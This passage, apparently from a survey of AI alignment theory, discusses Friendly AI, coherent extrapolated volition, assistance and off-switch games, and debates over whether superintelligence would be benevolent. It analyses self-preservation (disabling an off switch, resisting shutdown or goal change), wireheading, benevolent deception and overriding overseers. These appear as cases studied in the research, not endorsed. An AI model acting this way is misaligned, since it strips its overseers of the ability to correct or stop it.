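If the programmers object, only the 9,009 worlds in the middle column remain possible, and X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them. The objection lowers the AI's confidence that X is Friendly from 90 percent to 0.1 percent. These programmers speak up more often about bad ideas than good ones, so their silence raises that confidence to about 95 percent. Yudkowsky noted that he hadn't intended this side effect.

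An AI like this has a reason to keep its programmers around. Suppose Friendliness could mean either of two things, and the AI has a 90 percent chance of choosing correctly if it asks them and a 50 percent chance if it doesn't. Preventing them from answering would make it less likely to achieve its own goal. But its trust in them would have limits. If it had independent reason to think there was a 0.2 percent chance that they were badly deluded about themselves, nothing they told it could raise its confidence above 99.8 percent.

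This depends on the AI treating the programmers' remarks as evidence. Yudkowsky pointed out that calling a number a probability doesn't make it one. If the number goes up whenever somebody types "well done", the typing becomes the real goal. He imagined a programmer telling an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI proposing to turn the universe into copies of them. When the programmer protests, the AI offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction, because a crude patch has given it the goal of making him satisfied with its goals.

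An AI that learns values from its programmers needs some idea of where their knowledge comes from. Yudkowsky called this shaper/anchor semantics. A shaper is anything that causes people to hold the moral views they do, such as a belief in equality or a dislike of arbitrary distinctions. Suppose someone proposes that the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P should count for half. Most listeners would reject this immediately because they can see no reason for it. If the AI learned the dislike of arbitrary distinctions behind that verdict, rather than the verdict alone, it could reject the next such proposal by itself. When a programmer approves of something because of a sound principle and a factual error, the AI could also keep the principle, correct the error and reach a different conclusion.

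An anchor marks a judgement whose reasons nobody fully knows. A programmer might feel sure that a plan is bad but give a poor argument against it. If that argument fails, the AI should look for a better one before dropping the objection.

Yudkowsky proposed causal validity semantics to deal with mistakes in the design itself. The AI would treat its code as the result of people trying to build something, and would repair whatever went wrong between their intention and the code, as a typist who meant to write "friendly" corrects "frqendly" on the screen. If the programmers came to regret the whole architecture, including causal validity semantics, the AI should take that as a reason to rewrite itself.

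The hardest case is an AI that catches its programmers in a lie, because it then has reason to doubt everything they taught it, including their assurances of honesty. Yudkowsky hoped the AI would see that it also owed having any purpose at all to people, so if it rejected them entirely, it would have nothing to put in their place. He admitted that this argument would persuade only an AI that already cared about the intentions behind its creation.

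Alex_Altair's online summary of the design, *Creating Friendly AI*, gives a rough timetable. The AI needs external reference semantics once it can resist changes to its goals, and causal validity semantics once it can conceive of a crisis like the one over the lie. The programmers must therefore get a lot right early. The design tolerates errors in nearly everything they tell the AI about morality, but not a failure to make it care what they meant. The study describes how to make it care in words and diagrams, without a working program. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that his first attempt at the theory hadn't come close to being right, although he could see in it the foundations of his next proposal.

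### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) moves on to what an AI's goal should refer to. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his request but doesn't get him the diamond. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's term, is what he would choose if he knew better. To extrapolate it, the AI builds a model of Fred's mind and works out what he would decide after certain changes.

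In the simplest changes, Fred knows more facts and has longer to think. He also becomes more like the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve is dangerous, when the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. Finally, the AI models people growing up together and influencing each other, because someone reasoning alone might turn out worse.

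The AI also tracks how far it can trust the result. "Spread" is its uncertainty about what Fred would want, including cases where the answer depends on chance. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the answer to Fred as he is now. He would accept a short-distance answer as soon as he heard the explanation, but a long-distance one would baffle him.

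The AI acts where many people's volitions agree and few strongly object. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might cancel a mild and muddled one held by 60 percent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. He thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. When there is too much spread and muddle, a young AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

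Eliezer Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to be a starting point. The AI would first work out what humanity would want to replace CEV with, which might be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, or no AI at all.

Yudkowsky argued against a written list of values, first because it would leave too much out. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, so an AI given perfect copies of ten would still ignore the rest. A list would also lock in today's morality, and Yudkowsky thought later generations might condemn practices we consider normal, such as sending children to school.

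He also thought it unfair for programmers to decide for everyone. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were competent, cautious and afraid of ruining the future. It would be useless for him to tell them to adopt his values, or for them to tell him to follow the Qur'an. He argued that the best advice each side could both give and accept is to ask what everyone would want if they knew more and had grown up farther together. Each side can hope that reflection will prove it right, so neither has much reason to fight over who builds the AI. This seems an advantage over a list, but it works only for groups willing to take that chance. A group that expected to lose the extrapolated vote, or that thought most of humanity shouldn't have a vote, would still want to build the AI first.

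### Objections to CEV

People disagree about whose wishes should count. Yudkowsky would start with all living humans and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. Critics concerned with other sentient beings find this inadequate. When one correspondent suggested that a wise minority might have better goals than the majority, Yudkowsky replied that somebody would have to define wisdom, and that programmers who did so would be taking over the world by proxy. He also rejected the libertarian alternative of giving each person a separate wish, because it would lock in the programmers' rules for how those wishes interact. A collective process can later choose to become an individual one, but he saw no way to do the reverse.

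Yudkowsky admitted that a collective process could produce cruel results. If 80 percent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might allow anyone with a computer to create innocent minds and torture them, or vote to exclude the other 20 percent. He called this "a real possibility" but still refused to write in a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three wrong if he listed ten.

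As a safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it. He was uneasy about this too, because an American of 1800, shown the country in 2000, might have vetoed it in disgust at interracial marriage. After a veto, he would let the programmers try another version, perhaps one that starts from people with an added push towards altruism, but he would distrust a team that needed more than about three attempts. The judge brings back some of what CEV was supposed to avoid, because one person's present morality again decides what happens to everyone, though a veto gives the judge far less control than writing the list would.

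The extrapolated wishes may also never converge. Yudkowsky answered that the right output would then be that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense, and the attempt should fail visibly and safely. He expected more agreement than the news suggests, because many disputes rest on factual errors that more knowledge would remove. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the goodwill of a Gandhi or a Martin Luther King extends to everybody and adds up. The AI wouldn't need an exact figure for agreement either. It might be enough to be 99 percent sure that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree on some emergency measure.

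The argument that hatreds cancel out doesn't help with values that conflict without hostility. A monk and an explorer may wish each other well but want very different futures for humanity, and it isn't obvious that either is mistaken. Failing safely also has a drawback if other projects are close behind, because the team that shuts down its AI leaves superintelligence to be built by a team that never asked what people value.

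The AI might also do harm while extrapolating people's values. To predict what billions of people would think after years of reflection, it might simulate them in such detail that the simulations could suffer, and would die when the calculation ended. Yudkowsky replied that people already predict each other without creating new people, and that the AI would need only broad features of the result. He conceded that banning sentient simulations might bias the answer. The ban might even prevent the AI from extrapolating what people would decide about which simulations count as sentient, and he told readers to ask him again in a year.

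The most damaging objection is that nobody knows how to compute any of this. Yudkowsky said that he was describing what he wanted, not how to do it, and that no ordinary program could do it. His partial answer was that the first version only has to be good enough to find a better one. But an AI has to be very capable before it can model humanity's reflections even roughly, and it has to be motivated to obey the result before it has the values the result would supply. CEV therefore doesn't remove the need for something like the 2001 design. Yudkowsky ranked choosing a good target as only middling in difficulty and thought the hard part was designing any stable goal that doesn't wipe out humanity.

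Within two days of writing the proposal, he decided that he had confused a process for choosing a future with a description of a pleasant one, and he gave less weight to the rules about how much agreement the AI needs. They might appear in the first version, but only if they didn't make that version too hard to replace. He left the correction in the text and warned that he might abandon the whole idea in 2005. He and his colleagues were still recommending the general approach in 2010.

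Recent critics mostly doubt that there is anything for the AI to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal and argues that people instead have the particular morality of their own culture. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) places CEV in a tradition that treats moral disagreement as a mistake that better reasoning can clear up. It grants that careful versions are full of uncertainty, but objects that they still give the ideal precedence even if nobody can ever know what it is. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner of its own programme, which aims at human flourishing without assuming that flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint.

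This criticism is a little unfair to the 2004 text. Yudkowsky thought a grand unifying theory of morality was quite unlikely, and he denied that CEV would have any moral authority over someone who disagreed with it. The critics still have a point about the procedure. Even an AI that leaves open every question on which people truly differ has to decide which differences are real and which come from errors, and people often disagree about that.

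*Position* (2026) argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws. It accepts an idealized target but objects that CEV requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. An AI following CEV would also deceive people if it concluded that an idealized humanity would endorse some benevolent deception. Yudkowsky's 2004 text gives this worry some support, since he guessed that the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning.

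The paper proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. This is the kind of short written list he opposed, but it limits how the AI behaves without specifying what it should aim for. Leaving something off this list would probably do less damage than leaving something off a list of everything worth having.

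### Learning from what people do

A less ambitious approach is for the machine to learn what one person wants by watching that person. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and the machine finds behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. If a driver always slows down near schools, even when late for work, the machine can infer that she highly values children's safety.

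In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that giving a machine human values by having it watch people has two flaws. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning may learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have some. Second, the method assumes that the person is simply doing the task as well as possible. Someone making coffee efficiently won't stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long.

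They proposed a game for two players, a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. At each step $t$ both players see the state of the world $s_t$ and choose actions, $a_t^H$ for the human and $a_t^R$ for the robot. Both then receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which stands for what the human wants and which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates it by watching the human. Together they try to maximize

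$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R;\theta)\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The robot never adopts its own estimate of $\theta$ as its goal. It wants whatever the true $\theta$ makes valuable, so it has a reason to keep learning. This is close to external reference semantics, with the vague "something outside the AI" replaced by a variable in an equation.

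The human also has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the paper, a person can make two items, after which a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and each staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples. If she thought only of her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gets only 1, but the robot infers that she cares about both and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

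Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot did better on the true reward after demonstrations designed to be informative than after demonstrations that only maximized the demonstrator's own score. Experienced users therefore have good reason to teach, and a robot that assumes they are only maximizing their own score will tend to misread them.

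A designer may not know whether users will be trying to teach the robot through their behaviour. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares the two ways of guessing wrong. It proves that, in any game where the players share a payoff, a robot that takes behaviour at face value when the human is trying to teach does better than a robot that assumes it is being taught when the human isn't teaching. When in doubt, it is probably safer to build the robot that takes behaviour at face value.

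### Why uncertainty makes a robot defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the same idea to explain why a machine might let people turn it off. Suppose a household robot is about to throw away some boxes from a garage. It estimates an 80 percent chance that they contain junk, in which case clearing them is worth 10 to the owner, and a 20 percent chance that they contain the only copies of her family photographs, in which case clearing them is worth $-30$. The robot can disable its off switch and throw the boxes out, which has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2$. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell the owner what it plans to do and wait.

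The owner knows what is in the boxes. If they are junk she lets the robot carry on, and if they hold the photographs she presses the switch. Waiting is therefore worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$, which beats acting immediately by 6. In general, if $U$ is the value of the action to the human and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows it, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

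If the human always decides correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to fight the engineer because being unplugged could only make it win fewer games. Here, if the owner presses the switch, the owner knows something the robot doesn't, and the robot is better off stopping. MIRI's correction to the broom's score could at best make the broom indifferent to its button, whereas this robot prefers to keep the switch working.

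The result depends on the switch reflecting what the owner wants. If the switch shut the robot down at random 20 percent of the time, waiting would be worth only $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

Human error weakens the connection. Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whatever is in the boxes. Waiting is then worth $8 - 14e$, and the robot still waits unless she is wrong more than 43 percent of the time. A more confident robot is much less patient:

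| Robot's confidence that the boxes are junk | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the owner never errs | Error rate above which the robot won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 2.9% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of what its owner wants gains nothing by waiting for the owner's decision, and it will act without waiting if there is any chance that the owner will make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern with a more realistic model of error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs the robot might hold and any kind of human irrationality, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

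Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. This sensible exception is also the main reason to doubt that the result carries over to superintelligence. A machine that understood the world far better than any adult might see all of us as toddlers and ignore our attempts to switch it off. We might not lose much by that if it was right about what we wanted, but if it was wrong, the off switch would fail in the one case where people needed it.

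The machine could easily be both wrong and certain. Suppose the garage robot's designers assumed that people value possessions only for their resale price. However long the robot watches the owner, it can't learn that she loves the photographs, because no value of $\theta$ in its list represents that. It will settle on the best of the wrong answers and treat her attempts to stop it as mistakes. This is the problem of the incomplete goal again, except that the gap is now in the list of objectives the robot considers possible.

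Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating the robot's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

They also pointed out that in their model the robot can learn only from the human's decision about the switch. A real robot could disable the switch, open the boxes and decide for itself. If looking carries no penalty and always gives the right answer, this is worth 8. Waiting for an owner who errs 5 percent of the time is worth 7.3, so the robot would do better to look. A superintelligence would have many sources to learn from, including everything people have ever written about what they want, and the more it could learn from them, the less it would need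 anyone's permission.

### From one person to many, and from toy games to larger ones

Most assistance games have one human, but a superintelligence would affect everyone. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different preferences. Impossibility theorems about voting apply to such a robot, and people may have a reason to mislead it. Someone who mildly prefers one option might pretend to prefer it strongly, to pull the robot's compromise toward it. In the version the paper analyses, people first choose among the options themselves and live with the results, so they have less reason to exaggerate, because doing so can leave them with results they like less. This doesn't settle how much weight each person should get, a choice that CEV also requires.

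According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work on assistance games usually gave the robot about ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds where the task might be collecting lemons or gemstones. The paper's own environment has around $10^{400}$ possible goals, too many to list, so the assistant has to exploit the structure that the goals share. This is still far from everything people care about, and developers of the most widely used AI systems mostly rely on human feedback and written constitutions instead. But the work counters the objection that assistance games work only when the designer can write out a short list of human wishes.

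*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026) studies the theory of a human and an assistant who play repeatedly and learn as they go. It gives efficient algorithms whose average reward eventually reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of what the best pair of strategies in hindsight would have earned. The total shortfall from that level over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on a code that links the human's sequences of actions to the assistant's strategies, the total shortfall grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

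In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot sees the human's move before choosing its own, and the human takes account of what the robot currently believes. The paper notes that some human actions would typically make a robot less confident that it understands the situation, so it would choose not to act. Stopping is a good response for a robot holding a box of photographs, but a car on a motorway would need a safer one.

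These results all assume a robot whose payoff is defined as the human's own reward. An engineer can stipulate that in a simulation, where $\theta$ is a number in the program. In the real world, developers have to train a system on signals such as approval, clicks or completed tasks, and a system that learns to pursue those signals has no reason to defer to the people who produce them.

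## The case that greater intelligence brings benevolence

The first superintelligence might not keep a crude goal that its developers give it. People outgrow much of what they wanted at fifteen, and a mind far more intelligent than any human might outgrow a goal like making paperclips. If so, claim 4 of the worry fails, and it matters much less that developers don't know how to write human values down.

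Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is an objection to the idea that greater intelligence brings benevolence, since it implies that a superintelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions to the thesis, such as that a very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complex motives, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

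Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible. Even if true, it refutes only the claim that a superintelligence with a bad goal is impossible. An optimist can still argue that one is unlikely.

### Moral truth as a motive

One argument for impossibility comes from metaethics, the study of what morality is. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, takes it from Olle Häggström. It has three premises:

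1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. Minds can come to know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it (moral internalism).

It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

The argument needs both moral realism and internalism, and each has substantial support. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 percent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the real share lower. Many internalists also hold only a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate just those people who are psychologically normal or practically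 rational, or that other motives can outweigh them. A paperclip maximizer might not be psychologically normal in the relevant sense.

Dung argues that even if strong internalism is true, it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be benevolent. He considers a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no pull to follow it. A strong internalist can accept that such people exist, but would say that they aren't making genuine moral judgements. Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist would conclude only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

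A determined realist could answer that the machine must then have failed to understand something, and that a superintelligence shouldn't have such gaps. Bostrom replies that a machine might lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully and still be superb at planning. This reply is strong because the danger comes from the planning. He adds that a strong enough desire could override a moral belief, that high intelligence might not bring the kind of belief that motivates by itself, and that a powerful system might have nothing resembling human beliefs and desires.

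However, Bostrom only says that such minds could exist. He doesn't show that a system can become superhuman at planning without also developing moral sensitivity. The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that the two are linked. Dung reports that Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that a mind learns to respond to evidence and to ethically relevant features of a situation together. Removing the moral ability might then damage its other abilities. Railton says only that moral ability could be a deep feature of highly intelligent systems, not that every superintelligence must be moral.

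Dung replies that moral ability doesn't guarantee moral motivation, since a machine could write the best ethics papers in the world and not care about their conclusions. This reply is strong against the philosophers Müller and Cannon, who argue that a superintelligence should be able to reconsider whether its goals are sensible. It is weaker against Railton, whose claim is about how minds develop and so needs evidence.

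Dung offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, where engineers can train a system to be excellent at maximizing almost any reward they specify, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever, collecting points, instead of playing the game as intended. But games are narrow, and Dung leaves open whether an equally wide range of rewards could produce systems that can solve many kinds of complex real-world problems. He also doubts that the evidence extends to systems trained in other ways.

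### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips is considering whether to become benevolent. It expects to make a trillion paperclips if it keeps its present goal and a million if it changes, because a benevolent machine would make only as many as people need. It may know exactly how much better the second future would be for everyone else, but it compares the two futures by counting paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Similarly, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he would judge the change by his present values.

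Muehlhauser used this point in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), where the two discuss a machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser asked what "stupid" could mean here, since both men had defined intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever they were. He thought that if Goertzel meant stupid by his own standards, the machine wouldn't care and so would be unlikely to change its goal.

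Some agents would have a reason to change their goals. Bostrom mentions an agent with a final goal about its own goals, such as wanting to be motivated by compassion. Another might change its goals because other agents want it to. Neither exception offers much hope if a superintelligence has a crude goal and no powerful rivals.

People do seem to change their final goals, though. Dung first replies that a person's real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This seems weak, because a banker who gives up wealth to nurse the sick has changed something important about what she wants, even though she still needs to breathe. Dung's better answer is that AI systems may differ from people, because a training process separate from their reasoning may fix their goals.

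Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. The machine in the example, by contrast, knows exactly what its goal is and consults it before changing anything about itself. The argument is very strong for a machine like that, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would have to be like that, and Petersen and Goertzel dispute that it would.

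### Petersen's argument from complex goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that even "maximize paperclips" is a vague goal. It doesn't specify whether staples, C-clamps or clips 20 nanometres long count, or whether a clip still counts if there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. Programmers can't settle every question like this in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is.

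To learn, the machine needs a standard for judging when it is wrong. But if it uses another standard to correct its final goal, that standard seems to be its real final goal. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't change what someone wants unless that person already wants something else.

Petersen's solution is to make coherence the standard, since he considers it too formal to be a goal itself. The machine looks for the goals, plans and beliefs that fit together best, and can revise any of them. People seem to do this when they start with a vague aim such as happiness and spend years working out what it involves. When Scrooge comes to prefer warm company to money, it is hard to say whether he has a new final goal or has found a better way to reach an old one.

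The argument then goes like this:

1. A machine has to learn any complex final goal.
2. It learns the goal by making its goals and beliefs coherent.
3. To be coherent, its present goals must fit with those of its future selves.
4. Software can copy, split and merge, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. The machine's goals must therefore fit with those of all its successors.
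5. The machine is itself a successor of its human designers, so their purposes bear on what its own goal is.
6. The designers are connected to other people in the same way. The machine therefore looks for coherence among everyone's goals, which is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen thinks that Bostrom already accepts most of this, and that only the step back to the designers is new.

For the third step, Petersen uses an example from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel. To make sure the operation happened, she would have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self would know the whole plan. Bostrom thinks someone with this indifference could still be an excellent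 planner. Petersen answers that Hortense in effect changes her goals twice a week, and Bostrom himself says that good planners protect their goals from change.

If the whole argument is correct, the paperclip machine would consider why people wanted paperclips and decide to make useful ones. Even if a mad scientist had built it to take revenge on a former boss at an office supply store, it would look beyond her purposes to those of the people who came before her.

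The fifth step seems the weakest. The machine has a reason to care whether its successors share its goals, because the successors will be carrying them out, but it has no similar reason to carry out its designers' goals. A woman can know exactly why her parents wanted her to be a doctor and still become a painter without being incoherent. Yudkowsky's 2001 design faced the same difficulty with an AI that didn't already care what its designers intended.

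The last step has a problem too. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection to the older view that coherence alone makes an agent ethical. Gibbard thinks there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Blurring the line between persons wouldn't reform this Caligula, since he already wants everyone to suffer. To become ethical, he would have to give weight to what other people want, and coherence doesn't obviously require that.

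Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at only about 30 percent, lower than he would have said before reading Bostrom's book. Six independent steps, each about 82 percent likely, would give that figure. He also concedes that his argument doesn't cover a goal simple enough to need no learning. This is a large concession, because the worry is mainly about simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and a machine with that goal could become superintelligent, people would still be "in serious trouble". Petersen is inclined to doubt that such a simple goal could support a real mind, but he doesn't claim to have shown it.

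### Goertzel's open-ended minds

Goertzel has argued with Yudkowsky's institute about this for years. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) roughly reconstructed the institute's argument that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design will probably improve itself very fast, and will then probably end up as one of the vast majority of possible minds that don't fit human values well enough to keep humans around. He thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he rejected the premises. In the 2012 dialogue, he said that Anissimov had promised him a rigorous argument and hadn't yet produced one.

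His own argument, in the dialogue and in a later review of Bostrom's book, has four main premises:

1. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so other processes probably drive much of what any real mind does.
2. Those processes interact with the world and gradually change the mind's goals.
3. The minds that people build will not be random picks from all possible minds. They will grow out of systems that people design, teach and work with.
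4. A highly intelligent mind that develops in this way is very unlikely to arrive at a goal like the Mickey Mouse one, or to stay with it.

Goertzel (2015) concludes in *Superintelligence* that we can learn little about the superintelligences that will really exist from the dangers of a machine with a fixed utility function. He calls his alternative "open-ended intelligence", a term he takes from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas. They describe intelligence as a process in which many interacting parts become better coordinated, without any goal given at the start. Their examples include brains, beehives and the evolution of life. Goertzel expects something similar even of OpenCog, his own AI project. He designed it around explicit goals, but he thinks they may only get its development started.

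He is scornful of the words "in principle" in the orthogonality thesis. He argues that physics allows in principle that your head could spontaneously turn into a robotic three-headed chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, yet nobody worries about that. According to *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson draws a similar distinction with a "practical" version of the thesis, which concerns the values that are likely in a system that developers have trained on human-made content.

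Goertzel is right that a thesis about which minds are possible doesn't show that a bad mind is probable. Bostrom's other arguments, such as the one that simple goals are easier to build, have to show that. But Goertzel's second and third premises don't establish the fourth, because goals that drift can drift in any direction. In the dialogue he admitted that he had no rigorous argument that a machine would drift away from stupid goals, though he said the other side had no rigorous argument that a superintelligence with such a goal was possible either.

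By 2015 he also accepted that an AI that began with human-friendly goals and modified itself freely would probably lose them. His view therefore casts as much doubt on whether good goals would last as on whether bad ones would. He disagreed with Bostrom mainly about whether this would end the human race. He suggested that more advanced AIs might go elsewhere and leave people alone.

Goertzel has another argument against the idea that advanced AIs will protect their goals. In a struggle between powerful AIs, one that insists on preserving its utility function can build only successors that share it. A rival without that restriction has more designs to choose from, so it will probably build something stronger and win. This is a good reason to doubt that fixed goals would last in a competitive world. But the winners would be the systems most concerned with creating powerful successors, and they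 might have no use for people. (Goertzel doesn't think a simple competition of this kind is very likely.)

More recently, Goertzel and Montes coined the term "Value Evolution Thesis" for the idea that superintelligences will keep changing their own morality. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, contrasts it with a "Value Learning Thesis", on which an AI learns its values from people during training. Van Belle also cites their view that AI systems below human-level general intelligence may be more dangerous than the superintelligences that replace them, and their advice that well-meaning developers shouldn't hold back too much. That advice makes sense if values tend to improve as intelligence grows, but if they merely drift, following it leaves less time to find that out.

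### Rewriting the goal and then stopping

A machine that can rewrite its own goal might simply make the goal easier. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that every designed superintelligence will end up doing this. His example is a sliding-block puzzle with eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three grid. After $n$ moves, the machine scores

$$u(S) = \begin{cases} 100 - n & \text{if the tiles are in order} \\ -n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

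If the shortest solution takes two moves, the best possible score is 98. But suppose the machine can also change $u$ so that every arrangement scores infinity. No solution can score higher, so the machine makes the change and stops working on the puzzle.

Menezes thinks human designers can't prevent a superintelligence from reaching its own utility function, since by definition it can defeat protections that they can't imagine it defeating. Stronger protection would make things worse by prolonging the period when the machine is more intelligent than people but can't yet reach its utility function, during which it poses all the usual dangers. The machine might also start an evolutionary process before it managed to switch itself off in this way. Menezes considers evolved superintelligences the truly dangerous kind, because evolution selects for whatever persists, and a drive to persist would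 eventually override every other concern.

The argument depends on which function the machine uses to judge the rewrite. Suppose the rewrite takes one step. If the machine rewrites its goal and stops, the tiles are still scrambled, and it scores $-1$ under the original $u$. Solving the puzzle scores 98, so a machine that judges outcomes by $u$ will solve it. A machine will prefer the rewrite, with its infinite score, only if it aims for the highest final number regardless of which function produces it.

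Some designed machines could be of the second kind, though Menezes doesn't show that all of them would be. AI researchers call it wireheading when a system seizes control of its own reward signal. A machine that does this may still keep acting. If its reward can't exceed 1 unit per second and its goal is the largest total, it gains by running for as long as possible and by stopping anyone who might unplug it. Menezes avoids this only by letting the score be infinite, so that nothing the machine does can raise or lower it. A superintelligence that did nothing wouldn't be benevolent, though it would be harmless from then on.

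Menezes's fear of evolved minds is also relevant to Goertzel's hopes. Goertzel wants AI to develop with the openness of natural selection but without its methods, which he calls extremely cruel and wasteful. It isn't clear that developers could get that openness without those methods if many AIs were copying themselves and competing for computers.

### Kindness that pays

A selfish agent may still treat others well because doing so benefits it. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways greater intelligence might make an agent kinder. The agent might see an immediate advantage in kindness, develop a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that none of these is likely to be enough in a very intelligent AI unless somebody designs it to be benevolent.

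The wiki entry *Benevolence* (JoshuaFox, 2012) explains that people cooperate because they expect something in return, want a good reputation, or live in societies that punish bad behaviour. These motives work between parties of roughly equal power, but a machine much more powerful than people would have little to hope for or fear from them. Some people also come to value benevolence itself, a shift that Immanuel Kant described. The entry argues that a powerful AI would probably avoid any such shift, to protect the goals it already has.

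The point about power is hard to answer if the first superintelligence has no rivals, but the point about the Kantian shift is weaker because it again assumes that the AI has a definite goal and protects it.

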